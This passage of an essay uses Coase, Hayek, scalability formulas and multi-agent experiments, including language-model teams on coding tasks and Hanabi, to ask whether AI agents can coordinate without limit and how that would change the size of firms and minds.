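Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. As a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last, and the person running it may make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. Workers may also want more pay to join a large firm, because many would rather run a small business of their own. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend organising it.

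Suppose a furniture maker needs 1,000 jobs done each week, such as cutting timber or delivering a chair. The work itself costs the same whoever does it, but arranging a job with an outside supplier costs another £10. Organising the first job inside the firm costs 10p, the second costs 20p, and so on, because the manager has more to keep track of. The hundredth costs £10, so the firm does 100 jobs itself and buys the other 900. The table shows what could happen if AI made both ways of arranging work cheaper.

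| | Arranging a job outside | Rise in cost with each job inside | Jobs done inside | Total cost of arranging 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £10 | 10p | 100 | About £9,500 |
| Both costs halve | £5 | 5p | 100 | About £4,750 |
| Outside falls by 90%, inside by half | £1 | 5p | 20 | About £990 |
| Outside falls by half, inside by 90% | £5 | 1p | 500 | About £3,750 |

Coordination gets cheaper in all three cases, but the firm stays the same size in one, shrinks to a fifth of its size in another and grows fivefold in the third. Knowing that AI will make coordination cheaper is therefore not enough to predict the size of firms. Coase made the same point about the telephone. He expected it to make firms larger by helping managers organise distant work, but added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it reduced the cost of trading more than the cost of organising.

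Some of the abilities that might help AI systems coordinate would favour larger firms, and others would favour smaller ones. Copying a trusted manager and pooling what the copies learn would make it cheaper to organise work inside a firm, while quick, cheap arbitration and programs that can read each other's code would make it cheaper to deal with outsiders.

The balance between hiring and contracting may vary with the kind of work. An employer can move a worker to a new task in an afternoon, but a contractor usually needs a defined job that the customer can check. For routine work such as bookkeeping, AI could write the specification and check the result, so firms might contract out more of it. That would help less with research, because nobody knows at the start what the project will need. One of Coase's limits on firm size might disappear, since AI workers would presumably not ask for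 extra pay to give up the chance of being their own boss.

### The person on the spot

Coase's worry about putting resources in the wrong place becomes more serious when one planner runs a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no planner could gather all the knowledge needed to run one. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places, for example which cargo ships are about to leave half empty. Statistics omit these details because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in quality or location. The details also change from day to day. Hayek concluded that the people who know them should make the decisions.

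Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that they can learn enough about it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know that the mine has closed.

Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices. It would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it was worth in other uses. Otherwise it would have to work out the whole plan again after every small change.

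In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect that AI able to do all the cognitive work people do would weaken Hayek's argument in two ways. It could turn local knowledge into data that people can send elsewhere, and it could help a headquarters use far more data. A shopkeeper may once have been the only person who knew that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn such things from its tills.

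### Who should own the café?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with a model, illustrated by a chain of cafés. The simplest version has two local managers and a headquarters. Each can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and each receives the amount they would add, on average, if the parties joined the business in a random order.

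A manager who owns her café could keep running it if the bargaining failed, so she can expect a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can run them together and make everyone's effort more valuable.

Let λ be the number of times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters has both cafés to work with instead of one. Let α be the fraction of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could still get by running her café without headquarters. In the bargaining, what she could do alone has a weight of 1/2, and what she could do with headquarters but without the other manager has a weight of 1/6. Central ownership is sure to be better if the gain of (λ − 1)/6 is larger than the loss of α/2, which means

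λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could keep half the value on her own, running the cafés together would have to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from running them together would be enough.

This changes if only the manager knows what her customers want and she can't pass that knowledge on. Owning the other café then doesn't help headquarters bargain with her, because that café is useless without its own manager's knowledge. Central ownership weakens the managers' incentives and has no offsetting benefit, so local ownership is always better, which is the model's version of Hayek's argument. If AI can record what the managers know, headquarters can acquire that knowledge along with the cafés, and the earlier condition applies again.

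A larger chain also needs a headquarters that can handle all the information. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information from K of them, central ownership is sure to be better when

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α at one half, central ownership is favoured only if λ is above about 15 when headquarters can handle ten cafés, but the threshold falls to about 1.5 when it can handle all 100. By letting headquarters handle more cafés, AI could therefore favour central ownership even if the cafés depend on each other no more than before.

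The model is a limited guide to an economy of AI systems. In it, managers can work together only through headquarters, which leaves out the alternative Hayek preferred, in which they trade directly and coordinate their plans through prices. AI might improve that alternative too. The model is also limited because local ownership helps in it only by making managers work harder when they expect a larger share, an incentive that loyal AI managers wouldn't need.

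A chain could own every café and still let each manager choose the menu. So even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that firms will become much larger, many decisions could remain local.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some would. Machines may do badly in rare situations with little data, and signals take time to travel. Contracts between AI systems can't cover everything that might happen. The law may require a human decision, or people may simply prefer one, as they might with a judge or a therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

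### What computers have done to firms so far

Most of the evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review concerns older information technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

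American retailing has also become more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across industries, companies that invested more in information technology tended to become larger, though mainly in sales rather than number of employees.

This fits the prediction that better information processing makes firms larger, but retailers also had other reasons to grow, such as bulk discounts and cheap land outside towns. Size is also not always a sign of efficiency, and the economist Herbert Simon suggested that organisations may have grown large mainly by chance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave for further research whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated.

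Researchers will have to choose their measure of size carefully. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Such a company would be small by headcount but large by value. By Coase's definition, its size would depend on how much of the work its own agents did and how much it bought from others.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek wrote mostly about knowledge that somebody already has. Better communication can help a planner collect that knowledge, but some of the knowledge a planner needs doesn't exist yet.

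| What a planner might want to know | Would cheap communication provide it? |
|---|---|
| Which lorries are half empty today | Yes, if somebody records it |
| How an experienced baker judges dough | Partly, from recordings of her work |
| The most a buyer would pay | Only if he has no reason to hide it |
| Whether people will like a food nobody has made | No, because they don't know either |

Someone has to make the new food and let people try it. An AI system with every sales record in the country might predict the result better than a person, but it could still be wrong. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may always struggle to learn people's preferences perfectly.

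A central planner can run trials too. A company that owned every food shop could sell a new product in five of them and see how it sold. The need to experiment is therefore not in itself a reason to have many firms, as long as customers are free to refuse what they don't like.

Having many firms helps when a good idea looks bad. Suppose an inventor has such an idea, and any investor who looks at it has a 20 per cent chance of backing it. If she can go to ten investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 89 per cent. If one planner makes all the decisions, it is 20 per cent. Asking ten copies of the same AI system might be little better than asking one planner, however easily the copies could coordinate, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

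### How would a planner know that the plan was working?

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen accepts that planning has become much more powerful. Soviet economists had mathematical methods for finding the best plan, but applying them to the whole economy would have meant balancing millions or billions of quantities, far more than their computers could handle. Companies now routinely solve problems with millions of variables, for example to direct fleets of cars.

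A planning system also needs a target, and long-run profit is a poor one for everyday decisions because the result arrives late and doesn't show which decisions caused it. A company that goes bankrupt may have made millions of choices, any of which could have been the fatal one. Companies therefore use targets they can measure quickly, such as a product's number of daily users. But a company could reach that target by giving the product away, and eventually run out of money. Branwen argues that planning inside a firm needs a slower outside measure, such as profit, to correct such mistakes.

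He compares this to how DeepMind researchers trained 30 AI agents to play capture the flag in teams. Each agent learned from the points it earned during a match, which came often enough for it to learn quickly. But an agent could earn points while its team lost, so the researchers also looked at who won, and replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of the better ones.

An outside measure works only if the planner can't switch it off. Branwen describes patients who couldn't feel pain and wore a device that shocked them when they did something harmful. Some turned it off, did the harmful thing, then turned it back on. A company that owned the whole economy could defeat profit as a measure in a similar way. If its bakeries were losing money, it could raise the price of bread, because customers would have no other bakery to go to. Dai's suggestion that a merged company keep separate accounts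 for each division has the same weakness. If the company also sets the prices at which the divisions trade, it can make any of them look profitable.

Easier coordination doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. If every division pursues the wrong target quickly and loyally, the company will do more damage before anyone notices. Branwen concludes that firms can rely less on the outside measure as their planning improves, but should keep it as long as their internal targets might differ from what they want.

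Branwen's argument shows that a planner needs an outside check, but not that the check has to be profit. Engineers, for example, can test a bridge's strength by loading it. Profit can also mislead, since a factory may make money by polluting a river. Branwen offers the Soviet Union as an example of what happens without an outside check. But Soviet planners also lacked computing power and often received false reports, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the missing check.

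Competition is a fairly weak check even now. Branwen notes that badly run companies can survive for decades, and that the best ones don't take over because nobody can copy a firm made of people. As firms come to consist mostly of software, a successful one could make exact copies of itself, change some of them slightly and keep those that earned the most. Being able to copy workers would then improve the feedback from competition as well as make central planning easier.

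### Four predictions

Writers who expect cheap coordination still disagree about what it would lead to, mostly because they make different assumptions.

| Prediction | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| One controller of the whole economy | Organising another job never costs more than buying it, however large the firm is |
| Much larger firms | The cost of organising falls more than the cost of trading, but still rises with size |
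| Many small firms that trade through AI agents | The cost of trading falls more than the cost of organising |
| Minds limited only by distance | AI systems can share goals and thoughts so completely that only delay separates them |

Of the possible outcomes, a single controller requires the most conditions to be met. Suppose AI has made organising work so cheap that each job in the furniture firm costs only 1p more to organise than the last. Organising all 1,000 jobs in one firm would still cost about £5,000, while two firms with 500 jobs each would spend about £2,500 in total. Splitting up would therefore save money unless the two firms spent more than about £2,500 on dealing with each other. If every job cost the same small amount to organise, one firm would have no such reason to split, but it would still have to find good new ideas and notice its own mistakes, and governments might forbid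 it.

Patel expects firms to become much larger, since a company that can copy any worker has little reason to pay another firm's mark-up. But in *What fully automated firms will look like*, he uses Branwen's argument to explain why one firm need not take over everything. He also expects firms to guard their data and software more closely once anyone can copy skilled workers. General Motors could create engineers as good as Tesla's, but it would still lack Tesla's driving software and the data used to train it.

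A world of small firms depends on agents that can find suppliers, agree terms and check the work at very little cost. If two firms still lost many good deals with each other because each hid what it would accept, they would gain by merging.

If both kinds of cost fell almost to zero, thousands of specialised firms that traded constantly might work together as closely as the cells in an animal's body, which each do a narrow job and depend on the others for almost everything. It would still matter to people whether those firms had many owners or one. Someone who disliked one firm's terms could go to another if they had different owners, but if a single owner held them all, she would have to accept the terms or do without.

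Similar reasoning applies to minds. People have to carry their skills in their own heads because they can't borrow anyone else's. An AI system that could exchange skills easily might keep only those it used every day and borrow the rest, which would make it smaller and more specialised. Or it might absorb other systems and become a larger mind. Faster communication makes both easier, so it doesn't determine which will happen.

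The prediction that only distance will limit minds assumes that minds that absorb others outcompete those that don't, and that the parts of a very large mind keep the same goals. If both are true, a mind's size would depend on how long it could wait for a signal to reach its far side and return at the speed of light. A mind that needed an answer within a second could be at most 150,000 kilometres across, while one that could wait an hour could be 540 million kilometres across, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

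## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The size that firms and minds could reach depends on how hard it is to coordinate thousands or millions of agents, but most experiments have used fewer than ten. To choose between the two views, researchers need cases where the views predict different results and a way to measure coordination in people and AI systems on the same scale.

| | Asymmetry view | Common-limits view |
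|---|---|---|
| Agents become more capable | Coordination losses fall almost to zero | Losses from mistakes fall, but losses from delay and partial information remain |
| Agents become more numerous | Output keeps rising nearly in proportion | Each newcomer adds less, and eventually newcomers reduce output |
| Best team size | Limited only by hardware or demand | Perhaps larger than for people, but still limited by coordination |

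The two views differ over whether, as agents improve, coordination losses approach zero or level off above it. Both allow for better agents to coordinate better, so improvement alone doesn't favour either view.

### A common yardstick

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula for how much more work a computer system does as it gains processors. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) traces the formula to Gunther's work in 1993 and applies it to groups of robots as well. For N agents, output relative to a single agent is

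C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N−1) + κN(N−1)).

Here σ is the share of the work that agents must do in sequence, and κ is the overhead of keeping each pair of agents consistent.

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, σ is 0.05 and κ is 0.001. Five of the hours are sequential steps, which extra agents can't shorten. The agents split the other 95 equally. Each agent after the first adds a tenth of an hour for keeping it consistent with the rest. With 31 agents, the fastest team size, the job takes 5 hours for the sequential steps, about 3 for the shared work and 3 for consistency. The total is about 11 hours, which is about 9 times as fast as one agent. With 100 agents, the shared work takes less than an hour, but consistency takes almost 10 and the whole job takes nearly 16.

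The table shows output relative to one agent when σ is 0.05.

| Agents | κ = 0.001 | κ = 0.00001 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 31 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| 308 | 2.8 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 16.4 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 20.0 |

The last column is Amdahl's law, which covers the case where consistency takes no effort (κ = 0). Output then never falls as agents are added, but it can't exceed 1/σ, or 20 times one agent's output. When κ is above zero, output peaks at √((1−σ)/κ) agents. Cutting κ a hundredfold moves the peak from about 31 agents to about 308, but output there only doubles, from about 9 to about 18, because the sequential steps now take up most of the time. In the worked example at the start, which had no sequential steps, a hundredfold cut in overhead raised the best output a hundredfold.

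A lower κ is also different from a κ of zero. The last two columns differ by less than half a per cent with 31 agents, but with 10,000 agents, a team with the lower κ produces only a third as much as a team with a κ of zero. Someone who tested only small teams could easily conclude that the limit had disappeared when it had moved to a larger team size.

Coordination can affect σ as well. For example, the queue for Cursor's shared file would have raised σ even though the job didn't require a queue. A measured σ therefore depends on both the job and how it is organised, and better organisation may lower σ.

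Gunther compares the κ term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. In this term, overhead grows with the number of pairs, which may be wrong for a team organised as a tree. Researchers should therefore also measure how fast overhead grows, rather than assume the formula is right.

### Amdahl's law in teams of language models

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 small programming tasks. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent, so by Amdahl's law five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. In another, ten tasks formed a chain, which lowered the limit to 1.7 times. In a third, 16 tasks depended on one another, and the limit was 1.2 times.

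When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on the independent tasks and very little on the most dependent ones, as the law predicts. On the independent tasks, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still fell short of the limit, but teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

The agents did worse when they had to divide the tasks themselves. The median team then worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times when the researchers assigned the tasks. Agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before finishing the ones those tasks depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. But self-organised teams lost less time waiting for a slow member, because others could pick up unfinished tasks.

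Mieczkowski and colleagues leave Gunther's law to future work, and teams of five would be too small to test it well. With σ at 0.05, five agents produce 4.17 times as much as one if κ is zero, and 4.10 times if κ is 0.001. Ordinary variation between runs could hide that difference. With 100 agents, the figures are 16.8 and 6.3. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* points out that researchers have largely ignored what happens beyond the peak, which is where the two views disagree most.

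### People and AI systems on the same job

The most direct test would give the same job to human teams and AI teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 members, then estimate σ and κ for each kind. Comparing each team with a single worker of its own kind would remove the effect of the agents' greater speed. The job should require members to exchange a lot of information, as in designing a building, where moving a staircase affects the pipes and the wiring. If the job's parts were nearly independent, both kinds of team would do well and the test would reveal little about coordination.

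Each team should also be free to choose its own organisation. Otherwise, a comparison between AI agents that all talk to one another and people with a sensible manager would mostly measure the value of the manager. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* proposes limiting which agents interact, so that a team can divide the work without its overhead growing so fast.

If human teams peaked at 16 members while AI teams were still gaining steadily at 64, that would favour the asymmetry view. Similar peaks would favour the common-limits view. If AI teams also peaked, but at a larger size than human teams, each link between members would take less effort, but coordination would still limit team size.

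It would also help to measure how fast communication grows with team size. Anand calculates that dividing a team of N into groups in the best way makes total communication grow as N^(4/3), so doubling the team multiplies communication by about 2.5 instead of 4. More layers could in theory reduce this to 2, but only if the summaries passed between layers lost no information. If AI teams came close to 2 on jobs where human teams could not, that would be strong evidence for the asymmetry view.

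Anand also suggests that a large group with several objectives would disprove his theory if it stayed stable without spending resources on keeping its members' views alike. The theory passes this test too easily, because almost any group spends something on meetings, rules or training. Measuring the growth rate would be a stricter test.

### The same team size across model generations

Researchers could also compare a team of eight agents with a single agent each time a new generation of models appears. With σ at 0.05, Amdahl's law limits eight agents to 5.9 times the speed of one. If the team's speedup approached that limit over successive generations, better agents would be removing the time lost to coordination. If it stalled at 4, for example, some of that loss would not depend on the agents' ability.

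The tasks would have to get harder as the models improved. Once a single agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a team can raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, however well it coordinates. But harder tasks may also need more coordination, which would make progress look slower than it was.

Researchers could get round this by including tasks for which they can calculate the least communication any team would need, such as getting agents in a ring to agree on a value. They could then measure how close each generation comes to that minimum. Both views allow for agents reaching it, so that result would not settle the dispute. If the minimum communication took up only a small part of the team's time, coordination would hardly matter in practice, as the asymmetry view expects, but if it took up most of the time, coordination would tightly limit even perfect agents.

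### Text against internal states

Patel and Millidge expect AI systems to share thoughts without words. Researchers could test how much this would help by giving the same job to two teams of the same model, one that exchanges text and another that exchanges the numbers the model computes with. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that the work of communicating by text grows faster than the number of agents. If direct exchange slowed that growth, or raised the best team size from ten agents to hundreds, it would support the asymmetry view.

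A modest saving that left the growth rate unchanged would suggest that putting thoughts into words was not the main obstacle. The harder part may be working out who needs to know what. Even with a faster channel, the first copy working on the booking website would not have known that the second needed the client's message about dates. The test should therefore include some jobs where the sender knows what the receiver needs and others where it doesn't. Both teams should also have the same amount of computing power, since internal states contain far more data than a sentence and take more computation to process.

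### Copies against different models

If sharing weights makes coordination easier, a team of copies should do better than a team of different models that are equally good on their own. A large advantage for copies would support the argument that copying removes much of what makes coordination hard. If copies had no advantage, operators could still save on hiring and training by copying a good worker, but they couldn't expect the copies to work together better than different models would.

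Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which may be a disadvantage that has nothing to do with coordination. Suppose N copies estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of r. By a standard statistical formula, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of N/(1 + r(N−1)) independent ones. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with r in place of σ. If r is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimators, and no number of copies is worth more than five.

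A team of copies could therefore coordinate perfectly and still stop improving. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to detect this with a small trial. It fits a two-parameter formula to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. One parameter indicates whether more agents will keep adding evidence or the team will reach a hard limit.

### The lesson of Hanabi

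In the 2019 discussion of Dai's argument, somebody asked whether AI systems that beat people at games requiring difficult coordination would be convincing evidence. The suggested game was Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had just proposed as a test for AI research. Players work together to lay out cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the supply of hints is limited.

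Within a year, AI agents were scoring about 24 points. But Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that these scores depended on the agents' partners. They trained pairs of agents in several ways, then matched agents from different training runs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.0 | 2.5 |
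| Standard, with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Standard, with practice at judging cards | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Standard, with both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

The agents had developed private codes. One agent might use a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent it had not trained with took it to mean "play your second card". Each code worked well between partners who had learned it together, but the rules of Hanabi made no code more natural than another.

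Other-play discourages such codes by relabelling the colours at random during training, separately for each player. A simpler game illustrates the idea. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners who practised together could settle on any of the nine. Strangers who each picked one of the nine at random would match only a ninth of the time, so they should both choose the lever worth 0.9.

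Agents trained this way also did better with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading agent trained in the usual way. The players averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the conventionally trained one.

Other-play was less effective in larger groups. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three other-play agents scored 24.0 when they had trained together but 17.4 when they came from three separate runs. The paper's own method narrowed this gap. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) found that making agents act more randomly during training also helps them work with partners they haven't trained with. It claims the best Hanabi score yet for agents from separate runs.

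In most of these tests, the strangers had learned from the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether agents would still work together if different programmers had each written their own version of other-play. To imitate this, they made 11 versions by changing technical details of the code, and compared them in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents scored 4.89 on average with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions, a difference small enough to be chance. But every version used other-play, so they did not test whether agents trained with different methods would work together.

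Language models don't need to learn Hanabi from scratch. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and over 23 for the best specialised programs. Most of the leading models did worse as the number of players rose, but their scores fell less than the specialised programs' scores did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

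When Ramesh and colleagues mixed two models on a team, its score didn't collapse. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. A team with one Grok 3 Mini player and o4-mini in the other seats scored in between. One reason may be that both models learned from similar human writing, which would give them some shared conventions. Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models.

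Hanabi turned out to test two separate abilities, playing with copies of oneself and playing with unfamiliar partners. Dai's company of loyal copies needs the first, which AI systems had achieved in this game by 2020. Agents from different developers are more like the separately trained players, whose success with their own partners poorly predicted how well they would play with unfamiliar ones. A change in training removed most of this failure, so it was not a fundamental limit.

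### Results that could mislead

Weak agents can fail for reasons that have little to do with teamwork. In Hanabi, four of the best language models scored about 1 to 4 points lower when they had to keep track of past hints themselves instead of getting a list of possible cards from the game's software. Someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the drop on poor coordination. Wolski and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping 11 of their 22 agent versions because they played badly even with their training partners.

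Agents may also coordinate badly only because they lack practice. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on records of Hanabi games in which another model had rated the possible moves, and the small model's Hanabi score more than doubled. It also improved at a different game, in which ten agents each propose a number without seeing the others' proposals, aiming for a total that matches a hidden target. Its teams won about 72 per cent of these games, up from about 61 per cent. If a little training helps this much, the limit is probably not fundamental.

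The result can also depend on whether a team shares a single agent's computing budget or each member gets a full one. In the tests by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on the jobs whose parts depended most on one another, but worked only 1.13 times as fast. An operator with idle hardware might accept that, but one who pays for every token would not, so researchers should report both time and total computing.

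Evidence from organisations outside the laboratory is even harder to interpret, because better coordinators may take on harder problems. Suppose a firm that builds bicycles spends a fifth of its time on coordination. AI systems halve the time each exchange takes, so the firm starts building aircraft, which need twice as many exchanges for each hour of work. The firm has become much better at coordination but still spends a fifth of its time on it. Similarly, farming societies could raise armies that hunter-gatherers could not, but they still fought wars with one another.

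Amdahl's law can mislead in the same way, because it assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law, which Gunther also discusses, lets the job grow with the team. Suppose a job has 5 hours of sequential steps and 95 hours of work that agents can share. A hundred agents would finish it 16.8 times as fast as one. If the shared work grew to 9,500 hours and the sequential steps still took 5, the hundred agents would finish in 100 hours and a single agent in 9,505, a speedup of about 95 times. The sequential steps limit how quickly a team can do a given job much more than they limit how large a job it can do.

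### How far can research be done in parallel?

Whether AI only makes coordination easier or removes its limits altogether matters especially for research, because an AI developer might put millions of copies to work on it. Speaking to the research institute Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell criticised a growth model named after the economist Chad Jones that often appears in forecasts about AI. In that model, the pace of progress may rise more slowly than the number of researchers, for example as its square root, but it has no ceiling. Trammell thinks there must be one, because however many engineers a factory brings in to improve an assembly line, they can only make so much progress in five minutes.

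Evidence from small groups could point to the wrong answer, because the forecast that looks more cautious for a hundred researchers can be far bolder for a million. Suppose one forecaster assumes that progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and another uses Amdahl's law with a ceiling of 20 times the progress of one researcher. For 100 researchers, the square root predicts 10 times the progress of one, and Amdahl's law predicts 16.8 times. For 361 researchers, both predict 19 times. For a million, the square root predicts 1,000 times and Amdahl's law about 20.

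Trammell attributes the ceiling to slow communication between human brains and to the difficulty of dividing a project among people who only faintly understand their part in it. He therefore thinks the Jones model could also be too pessimistic about AI. A firm can't combine four employees into one mind, but AI developers can build larger neural networks, so they might get one integrated mind four times as large instead of four separate ones. The penalty for working in parallel would then shrink as the minds grew.

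Larger minds would help less with delays caused by real-world processes, such as experiments. If a drug needs three year-long trials, and each depends on the result of the last, the trials will take three years whether there are ten researchers or a million. A better researcher might still save time by designing one trial that makes another unnecessary.

Researchers could look for the ceiling on progress by giving AI teams of increasing size the same research problem and deadline. If progress levelled off, they could repeat the test with fewer, larger models that used the same total computing. If it levelled off at the same point, the cause would probably be the time that experiments take. If it levelled off at a higher point, larger models would have raised the ceiling, but the gain could come from their better judgement as well as from having less to communicate.
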